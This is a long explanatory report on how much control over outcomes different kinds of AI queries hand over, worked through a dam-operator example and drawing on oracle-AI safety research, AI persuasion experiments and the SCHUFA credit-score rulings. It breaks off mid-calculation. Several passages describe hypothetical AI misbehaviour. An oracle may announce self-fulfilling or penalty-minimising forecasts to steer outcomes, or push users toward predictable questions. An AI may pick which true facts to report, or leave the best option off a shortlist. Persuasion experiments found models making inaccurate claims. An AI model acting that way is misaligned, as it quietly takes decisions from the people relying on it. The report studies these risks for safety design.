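# How much control over outcomes different kinds of AI query delegate

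## Why the kind of question matters

People ask AI systems for facts, forecasts, advice, plans and working software, and some ask them to take over a whole job. These requests differ a good deal in how much of what happens next depends on the answer. AI safety researchers became interested in this difference because of an old proposal to keep a very capable AI in check by building it so that it can only answer questions, and leaving the acting to people.

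Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Later writers often add a condition about motives. For example, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, use the word for systems that answer questions, perhaps at a superintelligent level, without pursuing goals of their own. The 2012 definition is more useful for asking about control because it concerns only how the system affects the world, and an oracle with goals can give a reader the same answer as one without.

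Some current systems fit neither definition. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) describes systems that return a response like any oracle, but may first inspect files, change a database, check the result and repeat these steps. The person who asked may see only the reply, which arrives after the system has acted.

### Seven questions about one dam

To compare the different requests, suppose a dam operator expects a storm. On each of three days she must decide whether to open a gate, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible schedules. The risk of a flood is 30% if the gate stays shut and 5% if she opens it tonight. She could ask her AI system at least seven different things.

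| Query type | What the operator asks | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | What is the water level now? | A measurement |
| Prediction | How likely is a flood? | One probability |
| Counterfactual forecast | How likely is a flood with the gate open, and with it shut? | Two probabilities, 5% and 30% |
| Recommendation | Should we open the gate tonight? | Yes or no |
| Plan | What should we do on each of the three days? | One of the eight schedules |
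| Code | Can you write a program to control the gate? | Instructions that a computer carries out |
| Interactive policy | Will you run the gate for us? | An AI that works the gate as the storm develops |

To fulfill the last request, the AI must do more than answer, so it no longer fits the 2012 definition of an oracle. The request still belongs in the table as the far end of the range.

Statistics on how people use chatbots mostly don't separate these kinds of question, so they can't be used to measure how often people hand over a decision. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), for example, sorts each message into asking, doing or expressing. Asking covers both information and advice, so the operator's first four questions would all count as asking. The examples of doing include a project timeline and a server configuration file as well as rewording an email.

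### How an answer can settle what happens

The appeal of an oracle is that a machine that only talks seems unable to do much. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, was replying to people who found the idea obviously safe. Much of the reply is about the machinery: to find good answers to hard questions, a system has to search for knowledge and for better ways of thinking, and a search that powerful is itself hazardous. Yudkowsky also asked whether the oracle would think about the consequences of its answers, and care about them as its users do. A reader made the practical point in a comment below the essay: an oracle "has rather obvious actuators: it produces advice". (An actuator is the part of a machine that moves things.)

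An oracle affects outcomes through the people who act on its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out a research plan for an AI that explains the world without acting in it, concedes that this is true of its own design. Genewein and colleagues go further, counting a question-answering language model in a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text, though one with less control and a narrower channel. They add that even if its only goal were to make fewer prediction errors in future, it would benefit from making the world more predictable or steering users towards questions with predictable answers.

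An AI's answer can settle an outcome even if the AI has no motive to influence it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, is concerned about an oracle's freedom to choose among several answers that would each turn out correct. Heitzig does not see the oracle's influence itself as the defect, because people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by what it tells them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, draw a related distinction between predicting the consequences of actions and choosing outputs in order to bring consequences about. They want a system that only predicts, but they state that their guarantees do not rule out somebody using the predictor as part of a system that acts. Even an honest forecast can determine whether the valley floods, so how much an answer affects the outcome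 is a separate question from the AI's motives.

Delegated control is how much the outcome depends on which answer the AI gives, given how the asker will respond to each possible answer. Uptake is how likely the asker is to act on each answer.

Suppose the operator asks the AI whether to open the gate and will do whatever it recommends. Opening the gate carries a 5% risk of flooding and keeping it shut carries a 30% risk, so the AI's answer can change the risk by 25 percentage points. If she had already decided to open the gate before asking, the risk would be 5% whatever the AI answered, and she would have delegated nothing, even though the question and the AI are the same. A third operator, who is nervous, would obey "open" but overrule "keep it shut". She always follows advice to open the gate, but the answer makes no difference because she would open it either way. How often an operator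 follows one answer is therefore a poor sign of delegated control, which depends on whether she would act differently after a different answer.

Economists met the same problem in firms. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior knows the payoffs, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate knows them, she approves his proposal without checking it, because some of the projects are bad enough that choosing blind would be worse. Her expected payoff, before she counts the cost of informing herself, is

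EB + (1 − E)eαB,

where B is what her favourite project would earn her and α, a number above 0 and up to 1, is the fraction of B she can expect from his favourite. The second term is the part she owes to his choice. He has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, and at no point has she given up the right to overrule him.

In this case, the operator is the superior and the AI is the subordinate. If she can work out the right decision herself on one night in five, and the AI has an answer on nine nights in ten, its proposal determines the decision on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of nights. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and an operator with a storm on the way faces both. The model assumes that she is right to expect some good from the proposal (α is above zero), but real users may believe this whether or not it is true. *Relational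 Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that superior ability, "whether real or perceived", can give an AI informal authority that nobody granted it.

There is little direct evidence on uptake. In *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?* (2025), an interview study of people who used ChatGPT for long-term planning, most participants treated its plans as provisional outlines to adapt later. Their tasks, which included losing weight and managing anxiety, left time to reconsider, so we can probably infer little from the study about a control room at night. Uptake can also be partial. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) models an organisation that acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and an independently checked one, with the weight on the AI running from 0 to 1. This suits a decision about how far to open a gate, but if the gate can only be open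 or shut, uptake has to be a probability.

### Predictions and problems

One way to sort questions by risk is to separate predictions (what would happen if something were done) from problems (how to achieve something). Problems seem riskier. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes an AI that answers with probabilities, and warns that asking it for action plans could introduce a degree of agency and bring back dangers the design is meant to avoid. The dam example shows a simpler reason for caution. When the operator asks for the chance of a flood with the gate open, she has already specified the action, and the AI estimates a probability. If she asks how to keep the valley dry, the AI comes up with the action, possibly one she would never have thought of and cannot properly assess.

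However, several predictions together can solve a problem. The operator could get a plan without asking for one by requesting the flood risk under each of the eight schedules and adopting the schedule with the lowest. Some of the protection remains because she wrote the list and chose how to compare the schedules, but only while the list is short enough for a person to write out and understand. If a machine asks the questions, the protection is lost entirely. The same paper describes such a case, in which software repeatedly asks a predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carries out the reply. The software and the predictor together are an agent, even though each query asks only for a prediction.

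In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classifies machines rather than questions. As Katja Grace summarizes his categories in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. Bostrom thought that the difference between a genie and a sovereign is small, and that the ranking of the three by safety is less obvious than it looks.

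### What varies between the queries

Much of the trouble with any ranking is that the operator's seven questions differ in at least four ways at once.

Kinds of query differ in how many choices the answer settles, which is the easiest difference to count. An answer that reports a water level settles none by itself. A recommendation for tonight picks one of two actions, and a three-day plan picks one of eight schedules. A program settles even more, because it can fix what the gate will do in conditions that have not arisen and may never arise.

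The kind of question also affects who sets the aim. Opening the gate lowers the flood risk, but it may also waste stored water or soak the fields downstream. If the operator is given two probabilities, she weighs those effects herself. If she asks whether to open the gate, the reply already includes some weighing. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) similarly separates predictions, which are inputs to a decision, from a language model's recommendations, which are proposed actions with reasons attached. It argues that an organisation that routinely relies on such recommendations has begun to delegate its judgement. Some of that judgement comes from the company that sells the model. Park compared versions of one openly available model before and after alignment training, in which a developer tunes a model towards chosen values. The training made the model much less able to change its recommendation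 when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to, and it shifted the priority the model gave to different stakeholders. The study used constructed management scenarios, so the size of the effect at a real dam is unknown. But customers can rewrite their prompts and cannot change a commercial model's training, so the operator may not be the only person setting the aim.

Uptake also depends on the kind of query. A recommendation to open the gate has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas a program connected to the gate's motor will operate it unless somebody intervenes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the point more generally that choosing an adviser to consult is different from authorising it to act, and that people who are glad to consult an adviser may refuse to let it act for them.

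Finally, it matters whether anyone can correct a decision afterwards. The operator can revisit a three-day plan each morning, but she cannot put back the water she released on the first night. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that permission to act directly can change the speed, scope and reversibility of what follows, and takes away a chance to review the action beforehand. The same paper warns against treating every human signature as a review. A reviewer needs enough information, competence and time, and a practical way to refuse. An operator who must approve a gate movement every thirty seconds can sign off on each one but can hardly review it.

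The usual view, that delegated control rises steadily down the table from the lookup to the AI that runs the gate, is a hypothesis about typical cases. It is plausible because the lower rows tend to settle more choices and leave fewer chances to step in. Engineers have ranked automation similarly, on scales of up to ten levels. But the four features need not rise together. If the dam's standing orders require an open gate above a certain water level, one wrong reading from a lookup can open the gate or leave it shut. A detailed three-day plan has no effect if the operator files it and never uses it. The hypothesis therefore has to be tested separately for each kind of query, with uptake and the chance of correction stated in each case. It fails wherever the answer to a simple query affects the outcome more than the answer to a query further down the table.

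## Factual lookups and predictions: answers that describe the world

A lookup can delegate control over an outcome when a rule ties the user's action to the answer, even though the answer doesn't change the fact being looked up. Suppose a dam operator has standing orders to open the gate if the water rises above four metres, and tonight the AI is her only source for the level. She will open the gate if the AI reports 4.1 metres and leave it shut if it reports 3.9. The flood risk then depends on the AI's answer as much as it does when she follows its every recommendation.

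The lookup is still safer in one respect. If the water is at 4.1 metres, an accurate and honest AI can only report that, and whoever wrote the four-metre rule made the decision to open the gate. The AI could be mistaken or lying, but the operator does not rely on its judgement about what is best for the valley. She can also check the report by sending somebody to read the gauge.

### Choosing which true facts to mention

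A broader question gives the AI more choice over which facts to report. Suppose the operator asks for the important facts about tonight's storm. The AI could mention that the rain is heavier than expected and the reservoir upstream is nearly full, or that the last three storm warnings were false alarms and farmers have just sown the fields below the dam. Even if all four facts are true, she might open the gate after hearing the first two and leave it shut after hearing the last two.

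The best evidence on this kind of influence comes from politics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant in the treatment groups talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a set position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or giving facts and evidence. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

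Models told to give facts and evidence moved opinion most, by 10.6 points on average, against 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Knowing personal details about the participant added only about 0.4 points. Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim, although the correlation is loosely estimated (0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99). A month after talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

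The researchers then used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. However, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start, while getting 30% of its claims wrong.

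The models do not seem to have persuaded people through false claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions, they found no sign that inaccurate claims helped once they accounted for the total number of claims. This suggests that removing every error would leave much of the influence in place. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not compare a one-sided list of true facts with a balanced one, they instructed every model to persuade, and participants gave opinions without having to act on them. An operator who asks for facts from an AI with no side to argue may be much less exposed to this influence.

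### When no forecast can be right

Announcing a prediction can change the chance that it comes true. Researchers call this performative prediction.

Suppose the operator now opens the gate only if the AI announces a flood risk of at least 20%. If it announces 20% or more, she opens the gate and the true risk is 5%. If it announces less than 20%, she leaves the gate shut and the true risk is 30%. However well the AI understands the storm, the gate and the operator, it has no self-consistent answer to give, meaning a prediction that is still correct after people have read it and reacted.

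Heitzig recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in 1928 as a reason to think correct public predictions impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, replied with proofs that a correct public prediction exists if people's reactions are continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement changes the outcome only slightly.

The proof for a single probability uses f(p), the true chance of a flood after the AI announces p. A self-consistent answer is a p for which f(p) = p. Because a chance is always between zero and one, the difference f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must equal zero at some p in that range, and that p is a self-consistent answer. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 proofs used, extends the result to several quantities at once. The argument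 fails for the operator's rule because her reaction jumps. At p = 20%, the true risk drops from 30% to 5%, so f(p) − p goes from positive to negative without being zero.

A less rigid operator would make a correct forecast possible. Suppose she never opens the gate when the AI announces 10% or less, always opens it at 30% or more, and becomes steadily more likely to open it in between. For announcements between 10% and 30%, with all risks in per cent,

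f(p) = 30 − 25 × (p − 10)/20.

Setting f(p) = p gives p ≈ 18.9. If the AI announces 18.9%, she opens the gate with a probability of about 44%, and the flood risk is 18.9%. The forecast is accurate because it is self-consistent, but that doesn't make its effects good for the valley. If the AI had announced 30%, the forecast would have been wrong, but she would certainly have opened the gate, and the risk would have been 5%.

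If no correct number exists, the AI's forecast may depend on how its developer scores it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the common method of penalising a forecaster by the square of the gap between forecast and result. Under this method, a forecaster does best by stating the true expected value, provided the forecast does not affect the result. In the example of the operator with the strict 20% rule, a flood counts as 1 and no flood as 0. If the AI announces 19%, the gate stays shut and its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.81² + 0.7 × 0.19² ≈ 0.22. If it announces 20%, the gate opens and the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.8² + 0.95 × 0.2² = 0.07, so an AI that minimises this penalty will announce 20%.

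Suppose the developer instead penalises the gap between the announced risk and the true risk. Announcing 19% keeps the gate shut and is 11 points below the true risk of 30%, while announcing 20% opens the gate and is 15 points above the true risk of 5%. The AI will therefore announce 19%. Both penalties seem reasonable ways to reward accuracy, but the choice between them determines whether the valley's flood risk is 5% or 30%. The squared penalty favours the open gate because rare floods are easier to predict. That suits the operator here, but the same penalty would also favour an announcement that made a flood certain. A developer can remove this incentive by training the AI without feedback from the consequences of its own announcements.

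### When several forecasts would come true

Other questions have more than one correct answer. In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everybody works. If the oracle announces a chance of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, people's reactions make that the actual chance. However, 0.8 is unstable. If the oracle kept revising its forecast to match people's reactions, a forecast slightly above 0.8 would rise to 0.9, and one slightly below would fall to 0.1.

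All three numbers would be accurate if announced, so the oracle could honestly give any of them. The founder asked only for a prediction, but an oracle that announces 0.9 instead of 0.1 raises her chance of success by 80 percentage points, more than three times what was at stake in the operator's request for a recommendation.

Heitzig's remedy is to take this choice away from the oracle by having it report a set of values determined by a rule fixed in advance. The rule must do more than require the set to contain the chance that results from announcing it. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 would both meet that requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose. The full range from 0 to 1 would also meet it, but would give the founder no information.

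The stronger requirement accounts for a reader who believes only part of the answer. A founder told that the chance is 0.1 or 0.9 might believe only the 0.9. Heitzig therefore requires the set to contain exactly those chances that could result if a reader adopted some part of it, including the empty part, which amounts to getting no answer. More than one set may satisfy this, but the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that one of them lies inside all the others, and the oracle reports that one. The theorem applies even if reactions are not continuous. It requires only that a larger set allow at least as many reactions as a smaller one, which is always true here because the larger set contains every part of the smaller.

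The method therefore also works for the operator with the strict 20% rule. If the AI gives no answer, she leaves the gate shut and the risk is 30%, so 30% belongs in the set. If she adopts 30%, she opens the gate and the risk is 5%, so 5% also belongs in the set. If she adopts 5%, she leaves the gate shut and the risk is 30%, which is already in the set. If she considers both numbers, she will still either open the gate or leave it shut, so the risk will be 5% or 30%. No new number appears, so the process stops and the answer is the pair 5% and 30%.

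Both numbers are correct, but the answer doesn't specify which gate position each one applies to. The operator's rule doesn't cover two numbers at once, so she has to decide for herself. The AI has less control over the decision because it has given her less help with it.

The loss of precision is larger for the startup. Heitzig assumes that the founder would have a 0.4 chance of success without any answer, and that a vague answer pulls her chance towards 0.4. The smallest permitted set then runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus a few separate values up to 0.40. The set is pessimistic because reactions that start from 0.4 drift downwards, so it leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, even though either would come true if announced.

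A second version of the rule starts with every self-consistent number and the result of silence. It treats the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts alike and gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90. This range is so wide that it is hardly a forecast, and a founder who reads it ends up with a chance of about 0.41, almost the same as if she had never asked. If a question is not performative, both versions give a single ordinary probability, so people lose a precise forecast only where the answer would have had some influence.

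The designer still has to choose between the two versions, which Heitzig calls "a real modelling decision", but can do so once, before the oracle sees any question. A harder problem is that the method relies on the oracle's estimates of how people would react to answers it never gives. Nobody can check these estimates against events, because people react only to the answer they read. Heitzig leaves open how to make the estimates, and errors in them could still shift the reported set.

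### Asking only questions with a stable answer

Another approach is to be selective about the questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an oracle that must choose from a short list of permitted answers, one of which is blank. People read the answer, so it can affect the outcome. They call a question "top answer preserving" if the answer that would score best when the oracle stays silent is also the answer that scores best when it speaks. In symbols,

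argmax E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax E[R(o′)],

where o′ ranges over the permitted answers, R(o′) is the score for giving that answer, and o = ∅ means that the oracle gave the blank one. In their view the worst questions are those where the oracle can turn an unlikely possibility into a likely one by naming it.

In one experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a counterfactual oracle, one that answers as if nobody would ever read the answer. They invented 26 companies whose profits would be 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0 if nobody saw a forecast. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle learned to predict profits correctly for cases where nobody saw the forecast, but it was wrong when people did see it. For example, it forecast 6 for a company that would have earned 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8, or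 30% more. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5.

Suppose somebody asks which company will earn the most, and being named raises a company's profit by the same 30%. If the oracle names no company, the highest earner makes 25. But if it names the company that would have earned 20, that company makes 26 and becomes the highest earner. Any of the first six companies would earn the most if named, so the question fails the test. If being named added only 3%, the runner-up would reach 24.72 and still fall short of 25, so the question would pass even though the answer had some effect on profits.

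The condition does limit how freely an oracle can make its own answers come true, but a question can meet it and still give the AI a good deal of control. Suppose the operator asks whether there will be a flood tonight and opens the gate only if the AI says yes. If the AI says no or stays silent, the gate stays shut and "no" has a 70% chance of being right. If it says yes, the gate opens and "yes" has only a 5% chance of being right. "No" is the best answer whether the AI stays silent or answers, so the question is top answer preserving. But "no", the better-scoring answer, leaves the valley with a flood risk 25 points higher than "yes" would.

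### When a credit score counts as a decision

Courts have had to deal with predictions that determine someone else's decision. SCHUFA, a private German company, supplies banks and other firms with information on people's creditworthiness. It gives each person a score, the probability that she will meet a commitment such as repaying a loan, based on how a group of people with similar characteristics behaved. SCHUFA does not lend money or refuse loans itself.

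The main case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told OQ her credit score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

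The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA argued that it made no such decision because it only produced a probability, which a bank was free to use or ignore.

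The CJEU disagreed, finding that three conditions were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The processing was automated, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was a form of profiling. The effect was significant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the consumer's score was too low. Calculating the score is therefore itself an automated decision when a bank draws strongly on it.

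The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant could not require SCHUFA to explain an automated decision, because SCHUFA would not have made one. She could perhaps demand an explanation from the bank, but banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

In this report's terms, whether the score counts as a decision depends on uptake, so it would not be one if the lender barely looked at it. The bank still holds what Aghion and Tirole called formal authority, but if it almost always follows a low score, much of the real authority has passed to the company that calculates the score. A low score can also be hard to prove wrong, because once the bank refuses the loan, nobody can find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

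The ruling did not ban credit scores outright, because the GDPR allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to assess whether German law contained a valid exception (*The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). Hoffmann (2023) pointed out in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* that the judgment also leaves open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove whether it was.

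German courts soon disagreed about what credit agencies owed the people they score. In April 2025 a regional court, LG München II (2025), dismissed a claim, holding that an agency can rely on trade secrecy and has no duty to explain its scoring logic where there is no automated decision. Later that month another regional court, LG Bayreuth (2025), held that an agency must explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrecy does not remove this duty. In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court ruled against SCHUFA in a case about a consumer who had been refused a loan with a score of 85.96%. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the court required SCHUFA to give an individual explanation of the factors and weights behind that score.

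In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four lawsuits back to Dresden for a new hearing. The plaintiffs wanted SCHUFA to tell them more about their scores (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). If SCHUFA sends a firm a score and the firm refuses a contract shortly afterwards, courts will now presume that the score caused the refusal (Hubrig, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, 2026). An applicant can hardly be expected to prove that a better score would have got her the contract, because the firm might have refused her for another reason, such as low income, and she has no access to its internal records.

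The court also narrowed the right to an explanation. People can demand details of the calculation only after a score has put them at a disadvantage, so they can't demand them out of curiosity or to correct a problem before applying for a flat. Hubrig objects that this turns a right to know what companies do with one's data into a way of limiting damage that has already happened.

The four cases concerned an older scoring model, which SCHUFA began to replace in spring 2026. By June, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) had reported complaints about the new model's transparency in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* also states that SCHUFA has files on about 68 million people. A new provision on scoring in Germany's data protection act took effect on 20 November 2026.

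## Counterfactual forecasts: what would happen if

Suppose an operator opens the gate only when the AI announces a flood risk of at least 20%. Any single number the AI announces for tonight's risk will be wrong because of how she reacts to it. She does better to ask how likely a flood is if she opens the gate and how likely it is if she keeps it shut. The AI answers 5% and 30%, and both numbers stay correct whatever she does. Each number comes with its gate position, unlike the pair that Heitzig's method produced.

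The longer question works as long as the answer can affect the flood only through the gate, because the question specifies the gate's position. If she reads that the risk is only 5% with the gate open, she might send home the crew filling sandbags. The risk with the gate open might then be 8%, which would make the forecast wrong. She can avoid this by asking about the risk with the gate open and the crew on duty. A startup founder would find it harder to specify everything relevant, since a forecast can change her investors' mood and her own effort in more ways than she could list.

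A counterfactual forecast can still give the AI a lot of control. If the operator always picks the gate position with the lower forecast flood risk, an AI that swapped the two numbers would make her keep the gate shut, and the flood risk would be 30% instead of 5%. That 25-point difference is the same as with a recommendation. But she still chooses what to aim for. If the forecasts are 1% and 3%, she can decide whether a full reservoir is worth two more points of flood risk.

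### Why past floods are a poor guide

The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks causal questions on three levels, which *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) summarises. The lowest level concerns what goes together, such as how often the valley flooded on nights when the gate was open. The middle level concerns interventions, such as what would happen if the operator opened the gate tonight. The highest level concerns what would have happened in a case that has already turned out differently, such as whether opening the gate last Tuesday would have prevented the flood that occurred with it shut. Answering this last kind of question means inferring from the actual flood how bad the storm must have been, changing the gate's position, and recalculating the result.

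In Pearl's strict sense, the operator is asking about interventions. The name "counterfactual forecast" still fits because she can either open the gate or keep it shut, and the forecast for the option she doesn't choose describes a night that never happens.

Answers on a lower level generally can't settle a question on a higher one. Suppose the dam's records cover 200 storms, half of them heavy. In a heavy storm, the flood risk is 58% with the gate shut and 9% with it open. In a light storm, it is 2% and 1%. If the operator doesn't yet know which kind is coming, the risk averages 30% with the gate shut and 5% with it open. But her predecessors opened the gate in 90 of the heavy storms and only 10 of the light ones. On average, the records would therefore show floods in 8.2 of the 100 storms with the gate open and 7.6 of the 100 with it shut. An AI that read these frequencies off the records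 would tell her that opening the gate makes a flood slightly more likely.

### An oracle that answers as if unread

A counterfactual forecast predicts what would happen if the operator took a named action. The similarly named counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, without assuming that anyone then takes a particular action.

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed it so that an AI would gain nothing by manipulating its readers. After the oracle has written its answer, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally the draw triggers an "erasure": the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens in the world, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

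R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a scoring rule such as the squared penalty. Only erased answers can earn anything, so the oracle does best by giving the expected value of F on the occasions when nobody reads the answer. A message crafted to persuade somebody would earn nothing.

If the operator with the strict 20% rule receives no forecast, she leaves the gate shut. The oracle therefore answers 30%. She reads this and opens the gate, which lowers the risk to 5%.

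*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams to show why the design removes the incentive. In these diagrams, arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. The paper proves that an AI making a single decision can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward, once the arrows for information that is of no use to the decision are deleted. With an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the reward depends on whether the answer was correct. The AI then has both the means and an incentive to make its own forecasts come true.

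With a counterfactual oracle, one of these arrows is always missing. When people read the answer, the reward is fixed at zero, so nothing in the world affects it. The system scores the answer only when nobody has read it, so the answer can't affect the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the same idea as two parallel worlds. People read the answer in the actual world, but the reward depends only on an imagined world where nobody does.

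This removes an incentive but doesn't reduce the answer's influence. The operator still opens the gate because she read 30%, and she would still keep it shut if a faulty oracle announced 3%. The result also depends on drawing the diagram correctly. For example, if the oracle could tamper with the automatic scoring system, the diagram would need an extra arrow.

The design also has practical drawbacks. When an answer is erased, the operator keeps the gate shut and faces a 30% risk that night instead of 5%. If one answer in a hundred is erased, this adds 0.25 percentage points to her average risk. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so 500 training examples would take about 50,000 questions. When an answer is erased, she also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and forecast what would happen after she read the second oracle's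 answer.

The two ideas can work together, but only if somebody carries out the action in question. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors test the treatment when an erasure happens. Likewise, a counterfactual oracle can learn to forecast the flood risk with the gate open only if the dam's staff open it on some of the nights when the answer is hidden.

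Heitzig objects that the counterfactual oracle describes the wrong world. Its forecast assumes that the person asking never learns the answer, but she knows when she asks that she will read it. If the outcome depends on what she comes to believe, the forecast doesn't describe what will happen once she has read it.

How much this matters depends on what the operator wants the number for. The answer of 30% works well as a warning, because she needs to know the risk of doing nothing before she decides to act. The startup founder is worse off. In Heitzig's numerical example, her chance of success without any answer is 0.4, so a counterfactual oracle would announce roughly that figure. But once she and her investors have read it, their reactions lower her chance to about 0.31, and an investor who relied on the announced figure would pay too much. A counterfactual forecast largely avoids this problem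 because its premise can come true. If the operator opens the gate, the forecast for an open gate applies to her actual situation that night.

### Who draws up the shortlist

When the operator makes only one decision a day for three days, eight counterfactual forecasts cover every possible schedule and can take the place of a plan. If she sets the gate every hour instead, three days contain 72 decisions and 2⁷² possible schedules, or about 4.7 × 10²¹. An AI producing a billion forecasts a second would need about 150,000 years to get through them, so somebody has to choose a shortlist.

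Whoever writes the list of options makes most of the choice. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one schedule out of 2⁷² takes 72 bits. If the operator chooses from a list of eight, she supplies three bits and whoever wrote the list supplies 69. Many of those 69 will hardly matter, because moving one opening by an hour rarely makes much difference, but some may matter a great deal. Suppose the best possible schedule has a flood risk of 4%, and the AI offers her eight schedules that all keep the reservoir nearly full, with risks between 12% and 20%. Every forecast is accurate, and she picks the schedule with a 12% risk. She believes, with some justification, that the decision was hers, but the AI had left the 4% schedule off the list.

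She can keep control by writing the list of schedules herself. She might include the schedule from the last big storm, one that opens the gate every night, and one that leaves it open throughout. The drawback is that her list may well miss the 4% schedule.

She could also avoid the long list by deciding hour by hour, which takes only two forecasts each time, or 144 over the three days. However, the chance of a flood if she waits another hour depends on what she does after that. Waiting looks safe if the AI assumes she will open the gate in time later, and dangerous if it assumes she will keep waiting. Like the shortlist, this assumption influences her decision, and she may not know that anyone has made it.

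A computer could also search for the best action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), which is mainly about getting honest forecasts from competing predictors, shows that a decision maker can search a very large set of actions efficiently. But the operator would have to define "best" in advance, including how much water she would give up to avoid one point of flood risk. She would lose part of the appeal of forecasts, which was that she could look at the options first.

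### When only the chosen action counts

Even with a good shortlist, the forecasts have to be honest. Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy does not ensure honesty if somebody acts on the forecasts. Othman and Sandholm formalised this problem in 2010 for decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson had proposed. In these markets, traders bet on what would follow from each available action, the decision maker takes the action with the best forecast, and bets on the other actions are void.

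Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.1. A manager takes whichever has the higher forecast, and the forecaster's penalty is the squared error on that action alone. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.8 and 0.1, the manager takes A, and the expected penalty is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

If the forecaster reports 0.05 for A and the true 0.1 for B, the manager takes B, and the expected penalty is

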